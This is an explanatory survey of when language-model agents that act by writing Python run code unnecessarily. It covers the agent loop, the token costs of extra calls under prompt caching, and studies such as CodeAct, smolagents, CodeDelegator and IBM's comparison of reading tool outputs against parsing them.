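# Unnecessary code execution by language-model agents and its effect on reasoning

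## What a code-acting agent is and when running code is unnecessary

A code-acting agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by writing code, usually in Python. A program runs the code and returns the output to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. These agents analyse data, repair software and query services such as flight trackers. Some of the code they write is unnecessary. For example, an agent given a notice that states a flight's new arrival time may write a small program to extract the time, when it could have answered directly from the notice.

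Running code unnecessarily wastes tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. It may also weaken the model's reasoning. Whether code is unnecessary depends mostly on where the needed information is and how reliably the model can read it there.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output: the instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier steps and the results of its tools. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it, called the harness, has to reassemble the context and resend it with every request. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, explains this with Ark, a small coding agent he built for teaching and research.

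*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs each requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model answers the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt, including these calls and their outputs, has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query.

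In many agents, the model starts each round by writing a brief thought and then an action. The harness then returns an observation, which is the action's output as the model sees it. In a code-acting agent, the action is a piece of code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) named this arrangement CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. A tool called a code interpreter runs the code and returns whatever the code prints, or an error message. It can also keep variables for later code to use. A code step is one such round, from writing the code to reading its output.

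*Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, a 2026 paper on compressing tool outputs, approximates the context length after any number of tool calls as the total length of all the reasoning, calls and observations so far, and notes that observations can come to dominate this total.

### Where the information can be

Suppose a user is about to change planes and asks an agent for help. The information that the agent needs may be in any of four places:

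- It stands complete in the context. The flight notice gives the new arrival time as 15:25, and the user wants to know when the plane lands. This is a visible value.
- It follows from the context by a short inference. The plane lands at 15:25, the connection leaves at 16:05, and the user wants to know how long the change will be.
- It sits only in a file or an interpreter variable. The agent has downloaded a year of flight records and has printed none of them.
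- It is in the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that carry the model's general knowledge. The user asks which city Heathrow serves.

Running code is unnecessary when the value needed is already in the model's context or can be worked out from that context with a short inference. Code is needed for data in a file or a variable, because that data is not in the context until code prints it.

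In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, each at least 55,000 tokens long. They put each transcript in a Python variable instead of the prompt, so an agent had to run code to see the text. Once the text was visible, they favoured reading it over parsing it with code. Their prompt for a single agent recommends printing and reading the text in most cases, and allows parsing by program only where the agent is certain that it will work. For agents that can hand chunks of text to copies of themselves, the prompt forbids text-matching heuristics altogether. During training, a second model judged the copies' work and was told to reject any answer reached by pattern matching. The preference for reading was a practical judgement about long conversational text, and Gandhi and colleagues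 did not report a direct comparison of reading with parsing.

Tool overuse is the wider habit of calling any tool when the model could have answered without it. Most research on it concerns parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in a model's weights. *SMART* (2025) counts a call as overuse if the model's "parametric knowledge alone" would have been enough. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but adds calls that bring no information gain, which would cover a program that parses a visible value. Its experiments use mathematics problems and requests for which every available tool is irrelevant, so they do not test the parsing case.

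The mathematics problems are a little closer to the subject than the definitions suggest. Both papers draw on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Each question supplies the numbers and the model has to work out the rest, so it is inferring from the context, even if the skill comes from the weights. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) is further from the subject. It found that once an unnecessary tool was available, models failed on 1,056 of the 2,945 questions they had previously answered correctly, often without calling the tool. In one example, which involved no code, a model had correctly identified an anemometer from knowledge in its weights, but once it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

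Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, separate three reasons an agent might need a tool: the calculation is too large, the model lacks a fact, or the procedure is too long to follow without mistakes. In tasks of the last kind, the model has all the information it needs but may not carry out the steps reliably. For example, checking two meetings for an overlap is easy, but finding free slots across ten or more is hard, even though the model can see every meeting.

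### A test for an unnecessary code step

A code step is unnecessary if the model could have obtained everything it yields just as reliably by reading and reasoning over its context. Running code to extract a value from the context is therefore unnecessary when the whole value is visible, reading it is as reliable as parsing it, and the code has no other purpose.

An agent may not see its full history, because harnesses trim the context to save tokens. Ark resends only the four most recent rounds and a summary of the files and searches the agent has already covered. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) can replace an old observation with a stub that gives only the observation's length. It is reasonable for an agent to fetch a value again after the harness has removed it.

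The same two systems also guard against the opposite fault, repeating calls whose results the model already has. Valente's system prompt instructs the model to use an earlier result instead of repeating a read or a search. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* detects runs of identical calls and inserts a reminder that the agent already has the result. Fetching the same text twice is similar to running code to parse text that is already in the context. The safeguards suggest that developers expect such waste, but they don't show how common it is.

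Reading is very reliable for short, distinctive values such as a time, a price or a booking code, but much less reliable for long, repetitive ones. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 units long, and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All the models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below half on longer ones. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) narrow this finding by showing that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly but stop early or carry on too long when copying long runs of the same letter. The likely cause is that models keep their place partly by matching the last few symbols they copied against the source, which doesn't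 identify a single position when those symbols recur throughout it.

The need to copy a long string exactly is a good reason to run code, provided that the program can access the string. Code can copy a string from a file or variable without error, but if the string is only in the context, the model has to type it into the code first, and that typing is itself error-prone copying. The list task of Wen and colleagues tests this, because the model had to copy data from its context into Python. A parser for a visible value has the same weakness whenever the model has to paste the text into the program first.

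Counting over many rows is another legitimate reason to run code, since a loop avoids the errors a model can make by losing track when it counts in words. An agent may also run code to check its work, for example by adding up a column it has already summed by in-context reasoning, or to store a value for later code. If the next step is a program that searches for trains leaving after the plane lands, then putting 15:25 in a variable is part of that program and is not waste under the test.

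The reliability condition is a matter of degree, and whether a task meets it depends on the model. Sun and colleagues test this by having the model answer each task without tools and labeling the tool unnecessary wherever the model succeeds. The same procedure would work for visible values, by removing the interpreter and checking whether the answers get worse.

### What a step costs

In the flight notice example, the context holds 20,000 tokens when the notice arrives, and the user has asked when the plane lands. The model could reply at once, but instead it writes a line of Python that searches the notice for a time and prints it. The thought, the code and the observation together add 150 tokens. The harness must then call the model again, and this extra call reads 20,150 tokens to deliver a five-character landing time that the model had already read.

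If the agent takes *k* such steps, each adding *d* tokens to a context of *C* tokens, then the extra calls read *C* + *d*, *C* + 2*d* and so on up to *C* + *kd*. Added together:

extra input = *kC* + *d* · *k*(*k* + 1)/2

Five steps use 102,250 tokens. Rereading the original context five times accounts for 100,000 of these, and the text added by the steps accounts for only 2,250. The added-text total grows with the square of *k*, but at these sizes it would take about 266 steps to exceed the total for the original context. Writing a shorter parser therefore saves almost nothing compared with skipping the call, which avoids rereading the whole context.

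A context of 20,000 tokens is modest by current standards. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined two public collections of sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The sessions averaged 99,000 tokens in one collection and 140,000 in the other, with more than 80 steps each.

Prompt caching lowers the price considerably. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. An agent's prompts usually do, because the harness only adds text at the end. Bolin notes that with cache hits the cost of running the model over a conversation grows linearly instead of quadratically. If, for illustration, a cached token costs one tenth as much as a fresh one, the extra call in the flight example costs as much as 2,150 fresh tokens, with 2,000 for the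 old context and 150 for the new text. If a cached token costs *r* times as much as a fresh one, the general formula becomes *r* · (*kC* + *d* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2) + *kd*.

| Price of a cached token (fresh token = 1) | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no caching) | 20,150 | 102,250 |
| 0.1 | 2,150 | 10,900 |
| 0.05 | 1,150 | 5,825 |
| 0.025 | 650 | 3,288 |

Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, lists a standard rate of one tenth, with lower rates of one twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and one fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. The table leaves out two smaller charges. Writing new text to the cache costs a quarter more than ordinary input, and generated tokens cost five times as much as input. If 100 of the 150 tokens are thought and code, generating them adds 500 token-equivalents, which is no longer negligible at the lowest cached rates. By default, the cache expires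 five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so after a slow program the next call may be charged at full price for the whole context.

Park and colleagues found that, even with caching, re-reading accounted for up to 73% of the total cost of long agent sessions. They estimate that one simple text search at 100,000 tokens of context can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input, however little the search returns. At similar context sizes, sessions with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as those with fewer. These figures cover all kinds of tool calls, most of them presumably useful, and don't measure how many calls an agent could have skipped.

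Running code unnecessarily may also weaken the model's reasoning. Suppose the flight notice also says that the plane will now arrive at a different terminal, and the user wants to know whether the connection is still possible. A search for the time returns only 15:25. The model may then calculate that the user has 40 minutes and report that this is enough, without mentioning the terminal change, even though the full notice is still in its context. A cruder search that takes the first time in the notice might return the old arrival time instead. Zeng and colleagues suggest more generally that a needless call fills the context with text that carries no new information, which disturbs the reasoning around it. They offer this as an explanation for lower scores on easy problems, but their experiments do not isolate it from other effects of having a tool.

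## CodeAct and smolagents: agents that act only by writing code

How readily an agent writes code depends partly on its format, the kinds of output its prompt allows. Until 2024 most agents called tools in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, or in fixed-pattern lines of text. An agent that needed the temperature in three cities had to write a separate call for each. With CodeAct, Wang and colleagues had the model write Python instead. Each tool becomes a Python function, so one short program can look up all three temperatures and average them.

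### The case for Python

Wang and colleagues gave four reasons for the change. Code has loops and variables, so one action can replace several and pass one tool's output to another. Models are trained on a great deal of code and much less of any particular tool-calling format. Existing Python packages save developers from building a tool for every job. A program that fails returns an error message, which the model can use to correct its next attempt.

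"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested the argument that models use code well because they saw so much of it in training. It had 17 models make single tool calls in Python, JSON or text, using tasks from a benchmark called API-Bank. Most models did about as well or better with Python, though the margin over text could be small. Llama 2 13B, for example, made 38.1% of its calls correctly in Python, 37.3% in text and 8.5% in JSON. Proprietary models did much better with JSON than open models did, possibly because their developers had trained them on it.

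To test the value of loops and variables, Wang and colleagues wrote 82 harder tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance, most of which need several calls to several tools. Each model had up to ten turns per task. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with Python, 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON.

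CodeAct saves turns by merging several tool calls into one program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) likewise attributes CodeAct's gains mainly to tasks with parallel or combined calls. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) limited coding agents to a single code tool, and pass rates barely changed. If the answer is already in the context, there are no calls to merge. Wang and colleagues did not test that situation, because they built both experiments around tool use.

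CodeAct allowed the model to answer without code. In the harder experiment, each output was either an action or a plain-text answer. A sample system prompt for a deployed version also includes an instruction to stop running code once the results contain the answer.

The training data favours code even more. Wang and colleagues collected about 7,000 CodeAct sessions to fine-tune smaller models. For questions about tables, the prompt shows the first five rows and leaves the full table in a database or a Python variable. In one example, the question is whether the rider Bradley Smith lost a 2010 motorcycle race by more or less than four seconds. The visible rows list him second, 4.638 seconds behind, but the prompt still includes an instruction to write a query. Training on examples like this may teach a model to run code for values already in the prompt. Such examples are probably a minority,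 because Wang and colleagues selected the largest tables, where most answers should lie beyond the first five rows.

The same work offers some evidence that training only on code sessions can weaken reasoning in words. Wang and colleagues tested versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the GSM8K arithmetic problems without tools. The original model solved 52.1%. Training on code sessions alone lowered the score to 26.8%, while training on ordinary conversations alone raised it to 59.5% and training on a mix of the two raised it to 58.0%. Part of the drop may be due to format, since a model that has seen only code-writing examples may try to write code even when nothing will run it.

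### The smolagents prompt, step by step

smolagents is an open-source library for building agents from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It supports both JSON and code, but Hugging Face's *Agents*, the library's reference page, lists the code-writing agent as the default. Hugging Face's *Building good agents* reproduces this agent's system prompt, which sets out the following cycle:

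1. The model writes a thought that explains its reasoning and the tools it plans to use.
2. It writes a block of Python, which the library runs.
3. It uses `print()` for anything it will need to read in the observation.
4. Once it has the answer, it calls a function named `final_answer` from inside a code block, which ends the run.

The prompt's first rule requires a thought and a code block every time, "else you will fail", so the agent cannot reply with a plain sentence even when it needs no more information.

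The examples in the prompt show a sensible way to work within this rule. In one, the user asks for one word describing what the mathematician Stanislaus Ulam thought too much mathematics had done to Einstein's creativity. The agent finds an interview, prints it, and quotes the relevant sentence in its next thought. It then writes `final_answer("diminished")`, which only delivers the answer the model found by reading. Another example asks for the pope's age raised to the power 0.36. The agent reads the age, 88, in the observation and types it into the calculation without writing a parser.

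Delivering an answer this way costs only a few extra tokens, because no further model call follows. But the format may still invite unnecessary code. The model has to open a code block whatever it does, so writing a parser is a smaller departure than it would be in the middle of a written reply. In the flight example, a smolagents agent could deliver the landing time in three ways:

- It could read the time and write `final_answer("15:25")`, which takes one step.
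- It could search the notice with code, print the result and deliver it in a second step. This costs an extra model call and is an unnecessary code step.
- It could put the search and `final_answer` in the same block. This avoids the extra call, but the user receives a value that the model has not checked. If the search picks up the old arrival time, the model has no chance to notice.

This is an inference from the design, and neither Hugging Face document measures how often agents write such parsers. The prompt includes rules to call a tool only when needed and never to repeat a call with the same parameters, but these rules don't cover a text search in ordinary Python, which is not a tool call. Developers can also switch on a periodic planning step, in which the model lists the facts it has and considers what to do next without calling anything.

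### Formats that let the agent answer in words

KodeAgent, a Python library for building agents, prompts the model at each step to analyse the situation and then decide whether to write code or give the final answer. The model outputs a JSON object containing a thought and either code or an answer, but not both. An agent that has read the landing time can therefore answer without writing code. Symbolica, another developer of code-writing agents, offers a similar choice when the result is text, letting the agent return it from code or reply directly.

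KodeAgent also discards all variables after each block, so to use an earlier result, the model has to read it in the observation and copy it into the new code. In one of the prompt's examples, a search returns a list of web addresses, and the agent types the first one into its next program. Copying suits short values, but it would be risky for the long, repetitive strings that Wen and colleagues found models often miscopy.

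Separating code from the answer requires an extra model call when code is needed. A smolagents agent can add three numbers and return the total in one block, while a KodeAgent agent must call the model again to report the result. A model that has the option to answer in words may also still write code instead. KodeAgent's first worked example multiplies 25 by 4 by calling a calculator from code, which few current models would need to do.

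Hugging Face's *CodeAgents + Structure* (2025) describes another change to the format. In ordinary smolagents runs, the library has to find the code inside the model's free-form text. The variant forces the model to produce a JSON object with one field for its thoughts and one for its code. On four benchmarks covering mathematics, factual questions and research tasks, this raised the scores of most of the capable models by 2 to 7 percentage points on average. The agent still has to write code at every step, so the pressure described above remains.

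Hugging Face attributes the gain partly to fewer parsing errors, which occur when the library cannot extract the code. Across 15,724 runs, the 2.4% with such an error in the first call succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the rest. If the affected runs had succeeded as often as the others, the overall success rate would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points, so first-call errors are too rare to explain much of the gain. Errors in later calls may account for some of the remainder. Hugging Face also suggests that the compulsory thoughts field makes the model reason before it acts, but it did not test the two explanations separately.

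The change can make small models perform worse. They have to produce valid JSON and valid Python while also solving the problem, a burden that Hugging Face calls the "structure tax". In its example, Mistral 7B tries to search for the height of the Eiffel Tower but adds a stray quotation mark and comma, so the program fails. Hugging Face recommends the structured format for models with at least 32 billion parameters, and the library leaves it off by default.

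### A keyword filter in place of reading

Code can also replace a judgement that the model would have made better by reading. Imankulov (2026), in *The smolagents version*, describes a news reader he built with the default smolagents agent and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent had to collect stories from two technology sites, Hacker News and Lobsters, choose the relevant ones, and tag and summarise them. He gave it no special tools, so it wrote all the code itself.

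The agent downloaded both front pages into variables. It then wrote a list of 25 words, including "python", "ai", "ml" and "rust", and kept the Hacker News stories whose titles contained any of them, unless the title also matched a second list of unwanted topics. It assigned tags in a similar way. The filter matched parts of words as well as whole words. "Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions" received the tag "rust", presumably because "Trusted" contains those letters. "How to fix a laptop that reboots randomly" received the tag "ml" (machine learning), and "randomly" contains those letters. The summaries only repeated the titles.

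A model that read these titles would probably not make such mistakes. The outputs that Imankulov lists for the parsing steps are counts, such as seven relevant items on Hacker News, so the model probably never looked at the titles it was sorting. The agent also ran a validation step, which passed all 13 items. It checked that each item had the right fields but not whether the tags made sense.

This is close to a case of unnecessary code, except that the agent couldn't see the titles, because the pages were in variables it never printed. Downloading the pages and extracting the titles were good uses of code, but the agent should then have printed a few dozen titles and judged them by reading. Imankulov proposes a similar division, in which code or one agent collects the stories and a second agent reads and tags them. He deliberately kept the set-up simple and reports a single run, so his account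 illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Hugging Face's advice could encourage this kind of mistake. *Building good agents* recommends basing logic on deterministic functions instead of the agent's decisions whenever possible. That works well for tasks where a fixed rule gives the right result, such as fetching a page or converting a date. But relevance depends on what a title means, which an agent can judge better by reading the title than by checking it against a list of words.

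### Context pollution

Each failed program also adds its source, an error message and usually a second attempt to the context, and the model has to plan its next steps with all of this text present. Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeDelegator*, call this effect context pollution, which they define as the gradual dilution of task-relevant information as the debugging from one part of a task stays in the context during the next.

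Fei and colleagues began with a pilot study of 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings. They compared CodeAct with ReAct, an older design in which the model writes a thought and then a single structured tool call. Both agents used DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers sorted the tasks by how often four other models had solved them.

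| Difficulty | Tasks | Success, ReAct | Success, CodeAct | Context tokens, ReAct | Context tokens, CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 88.2% | 82.4% | 7,800 | 12,400 |
| Medium | 20 | 62.5% | 60.0% | 10,500 | 16,300 |
| High | 13 | 19.2% | 26.9% | 10,700 | 21,100 |

CodeAct used much more context at every level but helped only on the hardest tasks. Fei and colleagues conclude that the additional context is wasted on easy tasks, while hard ones benefit from what code can express. However, the differences in success are equivalent to only one task in 17 on easy tasks and one in 13 on hard ones, so they are much less clear than the difference in context length.

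In the CodeAct runs, longer contexts were associated with lower success on the easy and hard tasks, but not on the medium ones. This doesn't show that long contexts cause failure, because a failing agent often keeps trying, which lengthens its context.

CodeDelegator, the system that Fei and colleagues built in response, gives a better test. One agent, the Delegator, plans the work and never writes code. For each part of the task, it creates a new Coder agent that starts with only a description of its job and the data it needs. The Coder writes and corrects programs until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. It then returns the results, a short summary and, if it failed, a brief diagnosis. The system discards the rest of the Coder's work, so error messages never reach the Delegator.

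With DeepSeek V3.2, CodeDelegator solved 82.0% of τ²-bench's retail tasks, compared with 79.6% for ReAct and 70.2% for CodeAct. On the airline tasks, the scores were 63.5%, 58.5% and 59.0%, in the same order. CodeDelegator's advantage was larger on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks involving files, databases and web services, where it solved 38.4%, ReAct 25.8% and CodeAct 26.4%. ReAct did best on the database tasks, solving 52.4% to CodeDelegator's 41.7%. Fei and colleagues suggest that code loops sometimes failed partway and left the database in an inconsistent state.

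Fei and colleagues also merged the planner and the Coders back into a single agent that kept only basic tracking of tasks and variables. Its MCPMark score fell by 10.5 points to 27.9%, close to CodeAct's. This supports the idea that planning suffers when it shares a context with debugging, although a dedicated planner may also have helped in other ways. Their CodeAct baseline differed slightly from the original because the model passed its code as a string inside a JSON call.

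None of these tests distinguishes necessary from unnecessary code. If context pollution works as Fei and colleagues describe, an unnecessary parser adds little pollution when it runs correctly, but when it fails, it adds an error message and a retry to a task the model could have finished by reading.

### How often agents fetch what they already have

Brief searches of papers, issue reports and published traces found no measurement of how often agents use code to re-extract values they can already see. The labelling guidelines in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) do cover a similar habit. They class an action as "noisy" if the agent rereads a specification already in its prompt and doing so doesn't resolve a specific ambiguity.

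The nearest figures come from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. They examined 1,200 runs in which Claude Code, with one model, and the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent, with three, repaired real software bugs. They counted every retrieval of five or more lines that an earlier retrieval had fully covered. These repeats occurred in 64% to 92% of tasks and accounted for 5% to 11% of the cost, depending on the agent and model.

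Many of these repeats had a reason. In Claude Code, about half involved text that only a subagent, a helper with its own context, had read before. The main agent had received only a summary. Mini-SWE-Agent has no subagents, but it often fetched lines again to find their line numbers or to check an edit that had produced no confirmation. Other repeats came ten or more steps after the original retrieval, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the earlier text had become less salient to the model.

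They also found agents repeatedly writing nearly the same script. Among scripts the agents ran without saving, 81% to 93% of the repeats were probes that print information about the program, such as the value of a variable. Some of these would have been necessary, because the value may have changed since the last probe.

At least some of the repeated retrievals were avoidable. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general principles for the agents, including instructions to reuse the available context and to justify any rereading. With these principles, Mini-SWE-Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 52% fewer repeated retrievals on one set of tasks and 44% fewer on another, and it solved about as many tasks as before.

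## Reading tool output or writing a parser: IBM's test of 15 models

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answer questions about a tool's output more reliably by reading it or by parsing it with code. The team, mostly from IBM Research, had each of 15 models answer once by reading the output and once by writing a Python function to parse it. Both prompts contained the whole output, which makes this the closest controlled test of running code on values the model can already see.

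### How the test worked

The outputs were real responses from six web services covering hotels, car rentals, flight seats, shoes and company filings. They were in JSON, often deeply nested, and averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters depending on the service (very roughly 6,000 to 19,000 tokens). Kate and colleagues wrote 50 question templates and generated 1,298 questions from them:

- 580 extractive questions ask for a single value, such as the number of available rooms of the type "Atura King Room - Free cancellation". The answer, 20, is in a field called `room_count`.
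- 394 filtering questions ask for every entry that meets a condition, such as the hotels with free parking.
- 324 aggregation questions combine several entries, for example to count the shoes available in black.

Code is most likely to be unnecessary for extractive questions, because they concern visible values. It is better suited to filtering and aggregation, which involve going through many entries.

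In the reading condition, the prompt told the model to give only the answer. In the code condition, the model wrote a function, a program ran it on the tool's response, and the function's output counted as the answer. The model had one attempt, whereas a code-acting agent would have seen the result and could have tried again. But the function received the response automatically, so the model never had to copy the text into its program. The main score was exact match with the correct answer, ignoring differences such as capitalization, spacing and list order.

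### Results by question type

Kate and colleagues report that writing code was more accurate overall for 13 of the 15 models. Their detailed figures differ slightly. Code was ahead for 12 models when the prompt contained only the tool's response, and for 14 when it also contained a schema, which lists the response's fields and their types. With the schema, code was better for every model on both filtering and aggregation. Without it, one or two models were exceptions on each task.

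Reading worked better than writing code on extractive questions for 10 of the 15 models without the schema and for 8 with it. Even a strong coding model could do much worse with code. Without the schema, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 94.8% of extractive questions correctly by reading and 65.3% with code.

Kate and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual answers when GPT-4o switched from reading to code, with the schema in both prompts.

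| Question type | Accuracy, reading | Accuracy, code | Right by reading, wrong with code | Wrong by reading, right with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 90.5% | 79.7% | 14% | 1% |
| Filtering | 41.9% | 60.7% | 8% | 26% |
| Aggregation | 45.1% | 84.6% | 2% | 40% |
| All | 64.4% | 75.1% | 9% | 18% |

On extractive questions, the switch broke about 81 answers and repaired about 6. On aggregation questions it repaired about 130 and broke about 6. (The accuracy columns imply a slightly smaller net loss on extractive questions, 11 points instead of 13.)

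GPT-4o's programs almost always ran, so nearly all its errors with code came from programs that returned the wrong value. Such programs give an agent no error message to react to. Some errors arose because the hotel service had three fields for a room's name, `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, which held different values. Nested data also caused errors. One model was asked for the arrival airport of flight 1406, which landed in Helsinki, and gave Stockholm, the journey's final destination.

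### Wordy answers and the ban on reasoning

The overall scores probably overstate the advantage of code. The five models that did better with code on extractive questions were the two gpt-oss models, Llama 3.3 70B, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Qwen3-235B. When they read the tool output without the schema, they scored 27% to 49% on these questions, while the other ten scored 82% to 95%. The ten include Granite 3.3, which has just 8 billion parameters, so the five are unlikely to be that much worse at finding a value.

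More likely, they wrote too much. Exact match penalises any extra words, and Kate and colleagues cut off outputs at 1,000 tokens. On about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged six characters, the DeepSeek-trained Llama's answers averaged 1,044. Its output for the Atura room question began with the correct number, 20, and continued with several paragraphs of explanation. When these five models are left out, reading and code differ by less than one percentage point on average without the schema. With the schema, code leads by about 7 points.

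The reading prompt also asked for only the answer, which kept most models from counting or comparing in words. Kate and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the prompts for both methods asked the model to think step by step. They scored this experiment more loosely, accepting any output that contained the correct answer.

When models were instructed to reason, reading beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15, up from 5 without the instruction, and on filtering for 8, up from 6. The looser score favours long answers, because a short number can appear in them by chance. Even so, the result suggests that some of code's lead on harder questions arose because models weren't allowed to work them out in words when reading. On extractive questions, 14 of the 15 models did better without the instruction.

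### Length, position and the schema

Models read less reliably as the text grows, but some lose much more accuracy than others. Kate and colleagues merged records to build responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Over that range, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. At 80,000 tokens, they also put the record containing the answer in eight different positions, and models tended to do better when it was near the end. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. A parser for an 80,000-token response could therefore have been well worth running for Mistral Large but unnecessary for GPT-4o.

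Both methods became more accurate when Kate and colleagues cut the tool's response to the parts needed for the answer, about a twelfth of the original length. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They used the correct answers to decide what to keep, so these gains are an upper limit. But they suggest that tools that return fewer irrelevant fields could make many parsers unnecessary.

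Adding the schema improved scores for writing code in all but one model, by up to 13 points, but improved scores for reading in only six. A model reading the tool output can already see the field names and values, and the schema makes its prompt longer.

Code was most accurate when the prompt included the full response, less accurate with a shortened version, and least accurate with the schema alone. For example, the schema might describe a price as text without showing that every price begins with "USD", which the program has to remove before comparing numbers. A model often needs to read the data to write a good parser for it, so in this set-up writing a parser doesn't avoid the reading.

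### Sending each question to the better method

An agent could read the tool output for extractive questions and use code for the rest. Based on GPT-4o's scores in the table above, an agent that sorted every question correctly would reach 80.0% overall accuracy, compared with 75.1% if it always used code.

However, when Kate and colleagues asked four models to classify the questions, the best, DeepSeek V3, got only 80% right. GPT-4o got 77% right, recognising 99% of aggregation questions but only 69% of extractive ones. If the questions it misclassified were no harder than the others, GPT-4o would reach an overall accuracy of about 77% or 78% using its own classifications, two or three points above always using code. Kate and colleagues also warn that 50 templates are a narrow basis for judging a classifier, and that maintaining two methods makes a system more complex.

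IBM's later toolkit for agent developers leaves out this sorting. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a component, JSON Processor, that has a model write a parser for a long response and passes only the extracted answer to the agent. The paper reports an average improvement of 16% across 15 models, but this figure comes from Kate and colleagues' work and isn't new evidence.

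The component keeps the agent's context short, but it uses code even for extractive questions, which most of the models answered better by reading the tool output without the schema. The agent also sees only the extracted answer, so it would miss a detail such as the change of terminal in the flight notice.

### Newer models

Kate and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026. The closest newer test, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), compared placing a tool's report in the context with leaving it in a file for the agent to open. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes that an agent given a file needs an extra tool call to see the results, but can choose to read only part of them.

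The agents ran a chemistry simulator and answered 158 multiple-choice questions about its results. With the file, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 11.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9, although GPT-5.2's drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear change.

The losses came largely from agents reading a second file, which held only the values they had asked the simulator to write there. The file gave these values with more digits than the report did. When the report was in a file, the three GPT models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. In those runs, they usually relied on the second file instead. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

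Zhang, Chundur and colleagues then told the agents to answer from the report. GPT-5.2's accuracy returned to about the level it had reached with the report in its context. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help.

The agents decided what to extract before seeing the results, as a model does when it writes a parser for output it hasn't read. However, they did not write parsers, and the report was not in their context when they ignored it. The unchanged scores of GPT-5.4 and the Claude models suggest that Kate and colleagues' exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

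### Recursive Language Models

Using code is easier to justify when the text is too long for the model to read well or to fit in its context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system that stores the user's prompt, including any documents, as a variable in a Python interpreter instead of in the model's context. The model at first sees only information about the variable, such as its length and opening words.

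The model then writes code to search the text, print parts of it or divide it up. The code can also send passages, each with a question, to another copy of the model or to a smaller one. The code stores their answers in more variables, and the main model sees only a limited amount of what the code prints. The process ends when the main model puts its answer in a designated variable. This method still depends on models reading the text, but in pieces short enough to read reliably.

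Zhang, Kraska and Khattab compared the system with GPT-5 reading alone and with CodeAct agents, which had the text in their context and could also run code. The two CodeAct versions could additionally use either a search tool or calls to another model. Two of the tasks show when code helped:

| Method (GPT-5) | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 44.0% | 0.1% |
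| CodeAct with search | 38.0% | 24.7% |
| CodeAct with model calls | 40.0% | 28.4% |
| Recursive Language Model | 56.0% | 58.0% |

OOLONG consists of lists of short questions, which the model must sort by meaning and then count or compare. CodeAct did slightly worse than reading, although the difference was only two or three answers out of 50. It also cost much more, at $0.61 or $0.85 per task compared with $0.14. The agents had all the text in view and gained nothing measurable from being able to run code on it. The experiment does not show how much of the code they ran was unnecessary.

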